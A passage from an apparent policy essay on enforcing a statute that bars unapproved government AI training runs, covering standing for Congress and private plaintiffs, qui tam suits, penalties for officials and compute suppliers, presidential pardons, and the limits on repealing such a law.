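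A whole house of Congress is more likely than its individual members to have standing to sue, but its standing is not assured. When the House sued over Trump's border wall spending, the district court held in *U.S. House of Representatives v. Mnuchin* (2019) that it lacked standing to sue over the dilution of its legislative authority. The appeals court disagreed in *United States House of Reps. v. Steven Mnuchin* (2020) and let the House pursue its claim that the administration had spent money without an appropriation. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2021, after Joe Biden stopped building the wall. In a 2019 case from Virginia, the Court held that one house of a legislature could not assert an interest belonging to both.

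Besides limiting spending, the funding bar would help a house in court, because the house could claim that the President spent money it had refused to provide. Congress should expressly authorize each house to sue, but a house whose leaders support the President would not sue.

Private plaintiffs need a concrete injury, so Congress could write the statute for people likely to have one, such as an engineer whom the project fired for refusing to start an unapproved run, or a contractor who lost payment. The statute should expressly let them sue. Otherwise, they would face the dispute described by Public Citizen (2026) over whether people harmed by the executive's violations of the separation of powers can sue when no statute says they may.

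Congress could also let a private person sue a contractor on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Courts have long accepted that this reward gives the person a stake in the case. Some judges doubt that these suits leave the President enough control over law enforcement, so Congress should not rely on them alone.

The public notice in clause 3 offers another route. In 2025 two nonprofit groups won an order requiring the White House budget office to restore a website with spending data. The D.C. Circuit (2025) refused to suspend the order, describing congressional power over appropriations as "at its zenith". The budget office was still contesting the groups' standing in May 2026, according to a brief from the Campaign Legal Center (2026). A right to information could expose a secret training run but would not stop it.

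### Penalties and repeal

Because lawsuits are so uncertain, enforcement depends largely on whether the people who would carry out an unlawful order are afraid to do so. O'Keefe would impose civil and criminal penalties on employees who willfully break the ban and on vendors who willfully help them. Sanders and Casar's proposed bill against superintelligence goes further, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty."

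The President controls prosecutions and could pardon anyone convicted. A ten-year limit for bringing charges would at least let his successors decide whether to prosecute. A pardon generally does not cancel a private claim for damages, so civil liability is harder for him to remove.

Contractors may be easier to deter than officials. A company that supplies chips or computing has shareholders and other customers, and it will probably still be in business under the next President. Congress could forbid suppliers from providing computing for a covered step unless the order cited the number of the law approving it. A company's lawyers could quickly check whether that law existed without seeing anything classified. If it did not, the company could not defend itself by claiming that it had relied on the President's interpretation. Suppliers that went ahead anyway could lose their federal contracts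 and have to return the payment.

These penalties become less effective as AI takes over the work. If the project's existing models can write the training code and manage the data center, the President depends on fewer people who might refuse. The law could require those models to refuse to help with an unapproved step, but someone would have to check that their developers had built them that way.

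A later Congress can repeal any such statute. A clause requiring any repeal to mention the statute by name would make an accidental repeal less likely, but the Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress cannot bind the next in this way. Repeal would need both houses and the President's signature, as approval does, and could face a Senate filibuster. So a President who could get the law repealed could usually get his training run approved.
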